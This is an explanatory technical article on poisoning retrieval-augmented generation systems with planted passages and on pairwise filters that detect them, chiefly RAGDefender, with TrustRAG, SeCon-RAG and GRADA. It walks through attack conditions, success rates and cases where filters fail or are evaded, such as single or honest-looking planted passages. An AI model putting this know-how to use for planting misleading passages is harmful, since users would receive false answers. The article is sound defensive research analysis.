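# Detecting poisoned passages in retrieval-augmented generation by comparing them in pairs

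## How planted passages mislead a retrieval system, and where a filter can act

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model and a searchable collection of text, called the corpus. A search component fetches passages relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training data stops at some date and models sometimes make facts up. Relevant text in the prompt helps with both problems. However, an attacker who can add text to the corpus can plant passages that support a false answer to a particular question, and the system will then fetch these along with accurate passages.

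Pairwise filters, one family of defences against this kind of poisoning, compare the fetched passages with one another, estimate which ones an attacker planted, and drop or demote those before the model receives its prompt. Whether this works depends on how planted passages compare with one another, which in turn depends on what an attacker has to do to make them effective.

### One question through the system

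A user might ask "Where is the capital of France?" of a system that searches several million passages, each about a paragraph long. Before any question arrives, an encoder (a trained neural network) turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The same encoder or a companion one then embeds the question, and the retriever ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's.

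The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Some retrievers skip the division and rank by the dot product alone.

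The retriever returns the n best-scoring passages, where n is often five in experiments. This step is called top-k retrieval. The system puts these passages, the retrieved set, into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the supplied text, and the model writes its answer.

Without an attack, the passages retrieved for the question about France's capital might include an encyclopaedia entry and a travel guide that both name Paris, and a paragraph on Louis XIV's court at Versailles. All of these are benign passages, meaning only that no attacker planted them. The encyclopaedia entry and the travel guide are also golden passages, because they contain the correct answer. The distinction matters when judging a filter, because one that removes both golden passages could still keep many benign ones, such as passages about Versailles.

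The French question is single-hop because one passage is enough to answer it. "Which river flows through the capital of France?" is multi-hop if one passage names the capital, another names the river, and the model has to combine them. The golden passages for a multi-hop question may have little in common, which is a problem for any method that compares passages.

### The two conditions for a successful plant

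*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet to make the system give an attacker's chosen answer, such as "Lyon". The retrieval condition is that the passage must rank among the top n for the target question, so its embedding has to lie close to the question's. The generation condition is that the passage must steer the model to the attacker's answer, which the paper defines as the model giving that answer when the passage is its only context.

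They describe both conditions as necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, since a passage that never enters the prompt cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb, because a passage that fails the test on its own could still change the answer when combined with other passages.

Comparisons with simpler attacks support the need for planted passages both to be retrieved and to lead the model to the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions paired with a Wikipedia corpus, passages that only repeated the question filled the whole retrieved set but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. False text written with no special effort to be retrieved made up about half of the retrieved set and succeeded on 69% of questions. The combined attack succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions, the false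 text made up 99% of the retrieved set on its own, so on-topic text can meet the retrieval condition with almost no extra effort.

These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared as a string in the model's output, which can both overcount and undercount successes. In one of their examples, the model wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the string match counted this as a success. In another, the attacker's answer was "2" and the model wrote "two", so the match missed a real success. When the researchers read the answers themselves, their success rates for the version of the attack that needs no inside knowledge of the retriever came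 within five percentage points of the automatic ones. Papers differ on whether the correct answer must also be absent, so their ASR figures are not always comparable.

Accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%, because a model can give a wrong answer other than the attacker's or decline to answer. A filter that removed every passage would push ASR close to zero but leave the model with only what it learned in training. Even without an attack, the system in the PoisonedRAG experiments answered only 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, a dataset built on web pages, so any defence has to be judged against those figures rather than against 100%.

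### Who can plant a passage, and what they need to know

If a corpus is drawn from Wikipedia, the attacker can be anyone who can edit Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If the corpus comes from the open web, publishing a page may be enough. A company's private document store is harder to reach from outside, but an insider can write to it.

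The attacker in this literature is fairly weak. In the PoisonedRAG threat model (the list of what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do), the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add a handful of passages for that question. They cannot read the corpus, or inspect or query the language model. In the white-box setting they know the retriever's internal parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a publicly available retriever, but in the black-box setting they have no access to the retriever. Lacking this access makes the attack only slightly less effective. With five planted passages per question, the black-box attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts.

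An operator would not easily notice the planted passages, because routine quality checks on untargeted questions would still pass. Zou and colleagues tested the poisoned Natural Questions corpus with 1,000 such questions. The system retrieved passages planted by the black-box attack for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

Later authors disagree about the poison budget, the number of passages the attacker may plant for one question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting enough passages to outnumber the genuine ones takes substantial resources and raises the risk of detection, so they allow their attacker only one passage per question. They also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which seems a minor assumption, since an attacker can usually get it by asking the system before the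 attack.

How much the number matters is visible in an experiment from the 2024 preprint of *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou and colleagues fixed the retrieved set at five passages and varied how many of the five were planted. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
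| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage among four clean ones still succeeded about half the time. Clean passages often don't help answer the query. For 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack under way, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge how many of the top five passages were relevant, and for most queries the count was below three. The planted passage may therefore compete with only one or two relevant passages, while the rest cover a neighbouring subject.

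The table also shows that an attack can still often succeed after a filter removes most of the planted passages. On Natural Questions, cutting the planted passages from four to one, equivalent to a 75% detection rate, lowers ASR from 90% to 48%. A filter that deletes passages without replacing them may do worse, because the experiment replaced the missing planted passages with clean ones.

### Why checks on single passages fell short

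The obvious first defence is to inspect each passage by itself for signs of tampering. Zou and colleagues tried this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T words or word pieces it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece after the ones before it. Garbled or machine-optimised strings score high and ordinary prose scores low. So a defender sets a threshold and discards whatever lies above it.

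The planted passages were mostly ordinary prose, with their main content written by GPT-4, and any perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of them also caught a large fraction of the clean corpus. White-box passages were slightly easier to detect because tuning them to the retriever had made the text a little less fluent. The paper names cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model that supplied the perplexities, but this is a tokeniser, which splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced the scores. The finding is still plausible, because false text can be as fluent as true text.

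In their other main test, Zou and colleagues left the passages alone and changed the question. If a planted passage ranks highly because of the exact wording "Where is the capital of France?", then searching for "Which city serves as France's capital?" might miss it. They had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question and searched with those instead. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The white-box attack's rate fell by four to nine points. Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, which a paraphrase keeps, so a passage close to the original question generally stays close to the new one. On HotpotQA, the planted passages still filled every place in the retrieved set.

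These results date from 2024 and don't measure current systems, since the default answering model was Google's PaLM 2, long since superseded. The reasons behind the results are less dated than the numbers. Perplexity becomes a weaker signal as models write better, and a better encoder should be less sensitive to rewording.

Zou and colleagues also compared passages in a very simple way, by computing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every text in the corpus and removing exact duplicates. This had no effect on the attack success rate (ASR), because the language model that generated the planted texts worded each one differently. Pairwise filters are based on the fact that passages can be suspiciously alike even when every sentence differs.

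### Two opposite readings of a cluster

An attacker who can plant several passages writes all of them for one question and one false answer, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. Each passage must lie near the question in embedding space and support the false answer. Honest passages that mention Paris as the capital come from independent writers covering different subjects, such as tourism, administrative law or the Revolution. The planted passages may therefore resemble each other more than the honest ones do, so a tight cluster in the retrieved set is grounds for suspicion. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a filter built on this idea.

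Benign and planted passages are both retrieved because they are close to the question, so this closeness alone cannot explain why planted passages would resemble each other more than benign ones do. The extra resemblance has to come from their shared false answer and common authorship, and its amount will vary with the subject and the attacker's care.

The rival idea is that honest authors who independently describe the same world should agree, so a planted passage should stand out by contradicting the rest. On this view, agreement among passages is a reason to trust them, and some filters keep the passages that agree and discard the outlier.

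A filter can remove passages that closely resemble each other or favour passages that agree. Both approaches are reasonable, but they conflict. Suppose an attacker plants four close paraphrases giving the answer as Lyon, and one honest passage gives the correct answer, Paris. Removing similar passages eliminates the planted ones, while favouring agreement selects the wrong answer. If there is instead one planted passage for Lyon and four for Paris that various websites copied from the same encyclopaedia entry, favouring agreement selects the right answer, while removing similar passages may eliminate it. Each approach therefore depends on an assumption about how many passages the attacker planted or how varied the honest ones are, and there is no way to tell from the retrieved passages which assumption holds.

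"The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" contradict each other, but their embeddings may well be close together because the sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. High cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two passages agree on the answer, and filters that look for agreement often need another way to detect it.

### What the filter receives and returns

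A pairwise filter sits between the retriever and the prompt. It receives the question and the n retrieved passages, and returns either a subset of those passages or the same passages in a new order. The corpus, the retriever and the language model don't change, which makes a filter easy to add to an existing system. With n passages there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 10 for five passages and 1,225 for fifty.

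The filter has no access to the correct answer or to information about who wrote a passage or when it entered the corpus. Kim and colleagues also assume that the defender does not know whether any passages have been poisoned, so the filter has to run on every question, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. Because its decision depends only on the text, it must treat a given set of passages the same way no matter which of them the attacker wrote.

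A filter cannot recover benign passages that the planted ones pushed out of the retrieved set. Kim and colleagues assume that every planted passage outranks every benign one, which favours the attacker, but they also assume that at least one benign passage is retrieved. The second assumption mostly fails in the default PoisonedRAG experiment, where five planted passages compete for five places. On Natural Questions, planted passages took 96% of the places, so at most about a fifth of the questions had any benign passage in the retrieved set. Retrieving more passages than the attacker can plant leaves room for benign ones, but does not stop the attack without a filter. When Zou and colleagues retrieved fifty passages per question on HotpotQA, with only about 10% of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

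## How RAGDefender estimates the number of poisoned passages and picks them out

RAGDefender works in two stages. Stage 1 estimates how many of the n retrieved passages an attacker planted, a number that Kim and colleagues write as N_adv. Stage 2 ranks the passages by how strongly they resemble one another and removes the top N_adv, and the rest go into the prompt. The filter takes little compute, mainly because neither stage uses a language model.

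Kim and colleagues embed the passages with Stella, an encoder separate from the three retrievers in their tests, and compute the cosine similarity sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) of each pair of passages rᵢ and rⱼ. They say that Stage 1 relies on how similar each passage is to the question, but none of their equations include the question. After retrieval, the outcome depends only on how similar the passages are to one another and which words they share.

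Stage 1 has one mode for single-hop questions and another for multi-hop questions. Stage 2 is the same for both.

### Stage 1 for single-hop questions

The single-hop mode first sorts the passages into two groups by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each passage in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until two remain. Kim and colleagues prefer it to k-means, a common alternative, because k-means works best on round clusters and planted passages may form a group of any shape or size. They don't say how they measure the distance between clusters that hold several passages. The usual options are the distance between the nearest members, the distance between the farthest members, or an average over all members, and these can produce different groups.

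RAGDefender counts keywords to choose between the sizes of the two clusters, because clustering alone does not show which group the attacker wrote. One or two planted passages among five would probably form the smaller cluster, and four would form the larger.

It finds the keywords with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way to score how distinctive a word is. In its basic form, the score of a word t in a passage r is

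tf-idf(t, r) = (number of times t occurs in r) × log(n / number of passages containing t)

Kim and colleagues compute these scores across the retrieved set and keep the m highest-scoring words, with m = 5. (They also describe m once as the number of words taken from each passage, but the next formula needs a single list for the whole set.) Their reasoning is that a successful attack has to put particular words into every planted passage, so passages that hold most of the top words are suspect. The count is

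N_TF-IDF = number of passages that contain more than m/2 of the top m words

With m = 5, a passage counts if it contains at least three of the words. If n_min is the number of passages in the smaller cluster, the estimate is

N_adv = n_min, if N_TF-IDF ≤ n/2

N_adv = n − n_min, if N_TF-IDF > n/2

When most passages are full of keywords, RAGDefender assumes that most of them are planted and uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller cluster.

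RAGDefender uses the keyword count only to choose which cluster's size to take as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages. It never checks whether the keyword-heavy passages are in that cluster. The top words are also likely to come from the question's subject, so unpoisoned passages on that subject will contain many of them too.

Five passages can only split four to one or three to two, so for five passages N_adv is always between 1 and 4. The upper limit fits the assumption that at least one retrieved passage is benign. Because N_adv is never 0, the filter in this mode removes at least one passage from every retrieved set, even when none are poisoned.

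### Stage 1 for multi-hop questions

In a conference talk, Kim and colleagues gave the example "What university did the director of *The Dark Knight* attend?" One golden passage names Christopher Nolan as the film's director, and another describes his degree at University College London. Because these passages are so different, forcing the retrieved set into two clusters could easily group one of them with the planted passages.

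The multi-hop mode therefore skips clustering and measures how close each passage is to all the others. For each passage rᵢ it computes two numbers, which Kim and colleagues call concentration factors:

s_mean(i) = mean of sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the other n − 1 passages

s_median(i) = median of sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the other n − 1 passages

The estimate is the number of passages that are above the set-wide level on both:

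N_adv = number of passages with s_mean(i) > S_mean and s_median(i) > S_median

S_mean is the mean of all n values of s_mean, which equals the average similarity over all pairs. S_median is the median of all n values of s_median. Like the single-hop mode, this mode relies on planted passages being more similar to each other than legitimate ones are. Requiring both conditions makes the count less sensitive to one near-duplicate, which can raise a passage's mean a lot but usually moves its median less.

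At most half of a set of numbers can be above their median, so the multi-hop estimate never exceeds half the number of retrieved passages, however many the attacker planted.

Kim and colleagues worked through four passages in their talk, and the result differs from what their paper's formula gives. These are the similarities from their slides, with the means recalculated to three decimals:

| Passage | Similarity to the other three | Mean | Median |
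|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .01, .15, .16 | .107 | .15 |
| 2 | .01, .05, .06 | .040 | .05 |
| 3 | .15, .05, .23 | .143 | .15 |
| 4 | .16, .06, .25 | .157 | .16 |

(The slides give the similarity of passages 3 and 4 as .23 in one row and .25 in the other.) The average of the means is .112, and the means of passages 3 and 4 are above it. For the median, the talk uses a threshold of .10, which is roughly the median of all the pair similarities. The medians of passages 3 and 4 are above that too, so N_adv = 2. The paper's formula instead uses the median of the four medians, which is .15. Passage 3 only equals that value, so only passage 4 counts and N_adv = 1. If passages 3 and 4 are the planted ones, as the talk's answer implies, the paper's version leaves one of them in the prompt. The talk's version can also count more than half of the retrieved set as poisoned, which the paper's version cannot.

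### Stage 2: from a number to particular passages

Stage 2 receives only N_adv. It first decides how many pairs of passages to examine:

N_pairs = max(1, N_adv × (N_adv − 1) / 2)

The fraction is the number of pairs that N_adv passages can form, also written "N_adv choose 2". It is zero when N_adv is 1, so the maximum ensures there is at least one pair to examine.

RAGDefender then takes the N_pairs most similar pairs in the retrieved set and gives each passage a score:

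fᵢ = Σ sgn(sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)) × |sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)|ᵖ, summed over the selected pairs that include rᵢ

The exponent p is 2, which gives strong resemblance more weight. Doubling the similarity quadruples its contribution, so a similarity of .90 contributes .81 and a similarity of .45 contributes about .20. The sign function sgn (1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones) keeps negative similarities negative after squaring. A passage in none of the selected pairs scores zero. RAGDefender removes the N_adv passages with the highest scores.

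The number of selected pairs makes sense in the ideal case, where the estimate is correct and any two planted passages are more similar than any pair that includes a benign one. The selected pairs are then exactly the pairs of planted passages. Every planted passage has a positive score and every benign passage scores zero, so the filter removes the planted passages and keeps the benign ones.

If N_adv is 1, only one pair is selected, and its two passages have the same score. Kim and colleagues give no rule for choosing which one to remove.

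### Four false capitals and one passage about Paris

Kim and colleagues illustrate the single-hop mode with the question "Where is the capital of France?" and five retrieved passages. The four planted ones, r1 to r4, name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice as the capital. The golden passage, r5, calls Paris "the heart of France" and praises its landmarks, art and food.

This example is easy in one respect, because the golden passage never uses the word "capital". It is also slightly odd, because the attacker in the paper's threat model wants a single false answer and these passages give four. The planted passages resemble each other because they share a sentence pattern and all make a claim about the capital, even though they disagree on the city.

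Clustering puts r1 to r4 in one group and r5 alone in the other, so n_min = 1. The example uses m = 3 instead of the usual 5, and the top words are "capital", "France" and "city". A passage must contain at least two of these words to be counted.

| Passage | City | Top words it contains | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Marseille | capital, France, city | yes |
| r2 | Strasbourg | capital, France | yes |
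| r3 | Toulouse | capital, France, city | yes |
| r4 | Nice | capital, France, city | yes |
| r5 | Paris | France | no |

N_TF-IDF is 4, which is more than half of 5, so RAGDefender uses the larger cluster and N_adv = 5 − 1 = 4.

Anyone rebuilding the filter can infer some details they need from the published word scores. "France" occurs in all five passages, so the basic TF-IDF formula would give it log(5/5) = 0, but Kim and colleagues report a score of 0.2453. They must have used a variant that gives such words a score above zero. "Of" also occurs exactly once in each passage, so it would tie with "France" unless the developers had removed common function words beforehand.

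With N_adv = 4, Stage 2 selects six of the ten pairs. The paper prints no pair similarities for this example, so the following ones are invented:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | .80 |
| r1 and r3 | .78 |
| r1 and r4 | .76 |
| r2 and r3 | .82 |
| r2 and r4 | .79 |
| r3 and r4 | .77 |
| any pair with r5 | .55 or lower |

The six most similar pairs are the six among r1 to r4. The scores are then

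f₁ = .80² + .78² + .76² ≈ 1.83

f₂ = .80² + .82² + .79² ≈ 1.94

f₃ = .78² + .82² + .77² ≈ 1.87

f₄ = .76² + .79² + .77² ≈ 1.79

f₅ = 0

RAGDefender removes the four highest, and the model receives only the passage about Paris.

Only the order of the similarities affects which pairs the filter selects, so the values can be much lower than these. On a slide showing a shorter version of the example, without Nice, Kim and colleagues give similarities of 0.28 to 0.33 between planted passages and 0.10 to 0.14 between planted passages and the Paris passage. The filter still removes the three planted passages. The slide gives the Paris passage a score of 0.03, although the formula gives 0 because the passage is in none of the three selected pairs. The passage ranks last with either score.

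### Two copies of an honest article

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of five retrieved passages are benign copies of one article, perhaps a news agency report that two websites published with small edits. Their similarity is .92. The attacker planted two others, which support the same false answer in different words and have a similarity of .60. The fifth passage is benign, and no other pair has a similarity above .50.

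If N_adv is 2, which is the correct value, Stage 2 selects only the most similar pair, which is the two honest copies. Each copy scores .92² ≈ .85, and every other passage scores zero. RAGDefender therefore removes both honest copies and keeps both planted passages. The planted share of the prompt rises from two passages in five to two in three, so in this case the filter helps the attacker.

In this failure, Stage 1 may have already separated the planted passages from the benign ones. If the fifth passage is closer to the copies than to the planted passages, clustering would put the three benign passages in one group and the two planted ones in the other. If no more than two passages are full of keywords, the rule then takes the size of the smaller group, which is 2. But Stage 2 receives only that number, not the list of passages in the group.

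If the same two copies were retrieved with the four false capitals from the France example, the filter would remove all four planted passages, provided that Stage 1 correctly estimated N_adv as 4. The copies would make up one of the six selected pairs, and each would still score about .85. The planted passages would make up the other five pairs and score at least 1.2 each, so all four would rank above the copies. The ranking can tolerate an occasional similar pair of honest passages when N_adv is large, but not when N_adv is 2, so an attacker who plants fewer passages can be harder to catch.

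Removing duplicates before filtering would help with exact copies. *GuardRAG* (2026), which presents another clustering filter, does this by keeping only the higher-ranked of any two passages with a cosine similarity of .98 or more. The copies in this example have a similarity of .92, so this step would not remove them.

### Why two stages and two modes

The simplest version of the filter would cluster the passages and delete one cluster. Kim and colleagues added Stage 2 because the clusters can be wrong, for example when a golden passage ends up with planted ones.

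Suppose the retrieved set has two planted passages that name Lyon as the capital, a golden passage about Paris, and two benign passages about Versailles. The Paris passage is closer to the Lyon passages than to the Versailles ones, so clustering puts it with the Lyon passages and leaves Versailles as the smaller group. If the Lyon passages are the only ones full of keywords, the rule sets N_adv to 2, the size of the Versailles group. Deleting that group would remove two benign passages and keep both planted ones. Stage 2 instead finds the most similar pair in the whole set, and if that is the Lyon pair, it removes both planted passages.

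Stage 2 can correct the mistake here because the Versailles group happens to be the same size as the planted one. It can change which passages are identified as planted, but not how many. If the Paris passage also contained enough keywords to count, N_TF-IDF would be 3 and the rule would use the larger cluster, so N_adv would be 3. Stage 2 would then have to remove three passages, including at least one benign passage, most likely the Paris one because it is close to the other two.

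Stage 2 also needs an estimate of N_adv, the number of poisoned passages. When Kim and colleagues tested Stage 2 alone, they had to fix N_adv at half the size of the retrieved set. The full method did far better than either stage by itself.

The two modes reflect different expectations about honest passages. For a single-hop question, Kim and colleagues expect an attack on one specific fact to produce a dense cluster separate from the rest. For a multi-hop question, the honest passages may be as far from each other as they are from the planted ones, so there may be no natural second cluster. The multi-hop mode avoids this problem by counting the unusually central passages, but its count cannot exceed half the retrieved set, a limit the single-hop mode does not have.

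RAGDefender uses TF-IDF for the keyword step because it takes little compute. According to the RAGDefender paper, embedding-based alternatives would add overhead for little improvement. TF-IDF also gives Stage 1 some evidence that doesn't come from the embeddings, although a passage on the right subject can score highly whether or not it is true.

### What has to be true for the method to work

Kim and colleagues state some of these assumptions openly, and the others follow from how the method works:

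- The attacker has planted several passages for the question. A single planted passage has no planted partner to resemble, so Stage 2 can find it only if it happens to resemble a benign passage.
- The planted passages are alike. *InceptionRAG* (2026), a paper about a stealthier attack, describes RAGDefender's premise in much the same way, as poisoned passages often forming "a semantically coherent group". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of this.
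- The planted passages are closer to each other than benign passages are, either to one another or to the planted ones. Likeness among the planted passages is not enough, as the two honest copies show.
- The retriever has returned at least one benign passage. Otherwise there is nothing useful for the filter to keep.
- The operator knows whether a question is single-hop or multi-hop.

The third assumption can also fail when a planted passage imitates an honest one. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the question is what county Berne, New York, is in. The golden passage places it in Albany County, while the planted passage places it in Saratoga County and reads like an ordinary local description. RAGDefender missed the planted passage, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the two passages were too similar in meaning to separate.

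The question type is easy to tell on a benchmark, where all the questions in Natural Questions can go through one mode and all those in HotpotQA through the other. Users of a real system ask both kinds without saying which. Kim and colleagues hint at an automatic rule in the France example, where they justify the single-hop mode by a gap in the passages' similarities to the question. The planted passages score between .649 and .692 and the Paris passage scores .595, so the largest drop comes just before the last passage. But Kim and colleagues don't turn this into a formula, and elsewhere they choose the mode by question type.

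### The released code

PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists three releases of RAGDefender. The developers published versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 ten minutes apart on 25 October 2025, and version 0.2.0 on 14 May 2026. According to the usage instructions for 0.1.0 and 0.2.0, the operator sets the mode by hand, so the score gap from the France example does not affect the choice.

The quick-start example in PyPI's *RAGDefender* entry for version 0.1.0 uses the France question and the same five passages but runs them in multi-hop mode, although the entry advises single-hop mode for questions that need one document. This could change the result. With the invented similarities from the worked example, and .50 for every pair with r5, all four planted passages exceed the set-wide mean but only Strasbourg and Toulouse exceed the set-wide median, so N_adv is 2. The filter removes those two and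 leaves Marseille and Nice in the prompt with Paris. The talk's definition of the median raises the estimate to 3, which still leaves Nice.

The quick start would be a poor test in any mode, because each planted passage begins with the word "POISONED". The passages therefore share an extra word that no real attacker would supply.

The same PyPI entry describes the multi-hop mode as "similarity-based outlier detection", but the paper's formula counts passages that are unusually close to the others, whereas an outlier is usually far from them. The wording may just be loose, or the first release may have used a different calculation. The entry's integration example also passes the filter a `top_k` value of five, a setting with no counterpart in the paper's equations.

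PyPI's *RAGDefender* entry for version 0.2.0 describes the package as the paper's official artifact and refers to the paper for both stages. Its example has four passages, two naming Paris as the capital and two, marked as adversarial, naming Lyon. The formulas don't guarantee that the filter will remove the Lyon passages. If "capital", "France", "Paris" and "Lyon" are all among the top five words, every passage contains three of them, so the rule uses the size of the larger cluster. With two clusters of two, N_adv is 2, and the filter removes the two passages that form the most similar pair. Those could be both Lyon passages, both Paris passages, or one of each, since "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" have nearly the same wording. If it removes one of each, one true and one false passage remain.

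*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper by another group, shows that RAGDefender's released code catches most planted passages under favourable conditions. The paper tested the unmodified code on 100 Natural Questions targets, each with five clean passages and five planted ones from the PoisonedRAG release. RAGDefender removed 88% of the planted passages when they were in the form that the attack's code inserts into a corpus, and 83% when they were in the form that the release stores.

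## Other pairwise filters: close resemblance, agreement and contradiction

RAGDefender treats a close resemblance between passages as a sign that an attacker wrote them. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG start from the same idea, then have a language model check what the remaining passages claim. GRADA instead favours passages that resemble the rest of the retrieved set. ReliabilityRAG and MIRAGE use a model trained to detect contradictions, which can flag two passages as contradictory even when their wording is nearly the same.

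### Removing exact duplicates

The strictest form of resemblance is an exact match. The hash check that Zou and colleagues tried takes little computation, because a program looks up each passage's hash in a list instead of comparing every pair. But changing a single character defeats the check, so it had no effect against PoisonedRAG.

Duplicate removal can work against an attacker who reuses content. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) studies systems that retrieve images together with text. In one of its attacks, all the planted entries for a question used the same image, so removing duplicates left only one of them and made the attack much weaker. Duplicate removal had no effect on another attack, which used a different image for each entry.

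### TrustRAG: two clusters, then the model's own knowledge

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) look for planted passages that are similar but not identical. They expect these passages to be close together in embedding space because one language model usually writes all of them. In an example they plotted from Natural Questions, a single planted passage sat among the benign ones, but more than two formed a separate group.

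The first stage uses K-means to split the retrieved passages into two groups. K-means places two centres in embedding space, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It always produces two groups, even if none of the passages are poisoned, so the filter needs another test before it deletes either group. Zhou and colleagues use two thresholds, a cosine similarity of .85 and a ROUGE-L score of .25.

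ROUGE-L measures shared wording. For texts X and Y, with |X| and |Y| words,

R = LCS(X, Y) / |X|

P = LCS(X, Y) / |Y|

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) R P / (R + β² P)

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The constant β sets the balance between R and P. "The capital of France is Lyon" and "Lyon is the capital of France" agree. They have six words each and share the sequence "the capital of France", so R and P are both 4/6 and the score is .67. "The capital of France is Lyon" and "The capital of France is Paris" contradict each other, but they share five of their six words in order and score .83. ROUGE-L therefore does not measure whether two passages agree.

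The method section doesn't give a rule for combining the thresholds, but presumably the filter removes a group only if its passages exceed both. Zhou and colleagues added the wording check to handle a single planted passage. K-means will probably group that passage with benign ones, and a filter that always deleted the tighter group would then delete benign passages more or less at random. Since these passages share little wording, the filter with the check keeps the group. The planted passage also survives, so the second stage has to deal with it.

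In the second stage, the language model first answers the question from memory in fewer than 50 words, or writes "I don't know" if it is unsure. It then reads this response alongside the surviving passages and groups information that agrees. It is instructed to leave out passages that are irrelevant, that conflict with the rest, or that dictate an answer without any context. Finally, it compares the answers the groups support and picks one. This takes three model calls per question, compared with one for a system with no filter.

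When the passages alone can't settle a disagreement, the model can use what it learned in training. If one surviving passage names Paris as the capital of France and another names Lyon, a model that learned the capital in training will choose correctly. This should help least on recent events, which are a main reason for using retrieval. The model may have learned nothing about them, or it may have learned an answer that is now outdated and treat a correct new passage as the conflicting one.

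### SeCon-RAG: two tests before removal

Unpoisoned passages on the same topic can also form a cluster. To avoid deleting them, the filter in *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a passage only if two tests both flag it.

One test uses K-means again, this time with K clusters, and measures how similar each passage is to the centre of its cluster. According to the paper's text, passages very close to the centre are suspect, but the printed formula flags those at or below the threshold, which are far from the centre. The inequality is presumably printed the wrong way round, and anyone rebuilding the filter would need to reverse it. Si and colleagues found that results changed little for thresholds between .86 and .90. These thresholds aren't directly comparable with TrustRAG's .85, because SeCon-RAG first rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1. If it uses the common formula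 (1 + cos)/2, a threshold of .88 corresponds to an ordinary cosine similarity of .76.

For the other test, a language model lists the people, places and things in each passage, the relations between them, and the passage's apparent purpose. The lists form a small graph whose edges are the stated relations. A language model then compares this graph with graphs from ten documents per dataset that the researchers had hand-picked as correct, and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Passages that score below a threshold are suspect, and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 worked about equally well.

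Si and colleagues reason that correct passages have densely connected graphs, while false claims tend to be poorly connected to the text around them. This seems a weak test of truth, because ten documents cannot cover the facts behind every question. The score must depend largely on whether a passage is coherent, and a careful attacker can write a coherent false passage.

Requiring both flags before removing a passage should keep benign passages that happen to be alike. It also makes the filter easier to evade, since a planted passage is kept if it avoids either flag.

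As written, the equations apply both tests to the whole corpus before retrieval, which would take millions of model calls for a corpus like Natural Questions. But the paper refers to "candidate documents", so in practice the tests may run on a much smaller set.

After retrieval, SeCon-RAG uses a language model to check whether each passage fits the question, the other retrieved passages, and the model's own knowledge. The model labels each passage as poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers from the trustworthy ones.

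TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG therefore count resemblance against a passage during clustering but later count agreement in its favour. The two uses are compatible if clustering has already removed most of the planted passages. If four planted passages naming Lyon get through, they agree with each other, and only the model's own knowledge supports Paris.

*Divide and Doubt* (2026), a paper about planting more varied passages, describes both systems as using clustering to suppress redundant evidence. Honest text is often redundant too. *GuardRAG*, which also prunes suspicious clusters, lists among its limitations that highly correlated benign passages can look like coordinated poison, and that a small number of planted passages may not form a recognisable cluster.

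### GRADA: support from the other passages

*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) ranks passages higher the more they resemble the other passages. An attacker makes a planted passage resemble the question so that the retriever will find it, but has no particular reason to make it resemble the benign passages. The paper reports an average similarity of .82 between benign passages and .35 between planted and benign ones.

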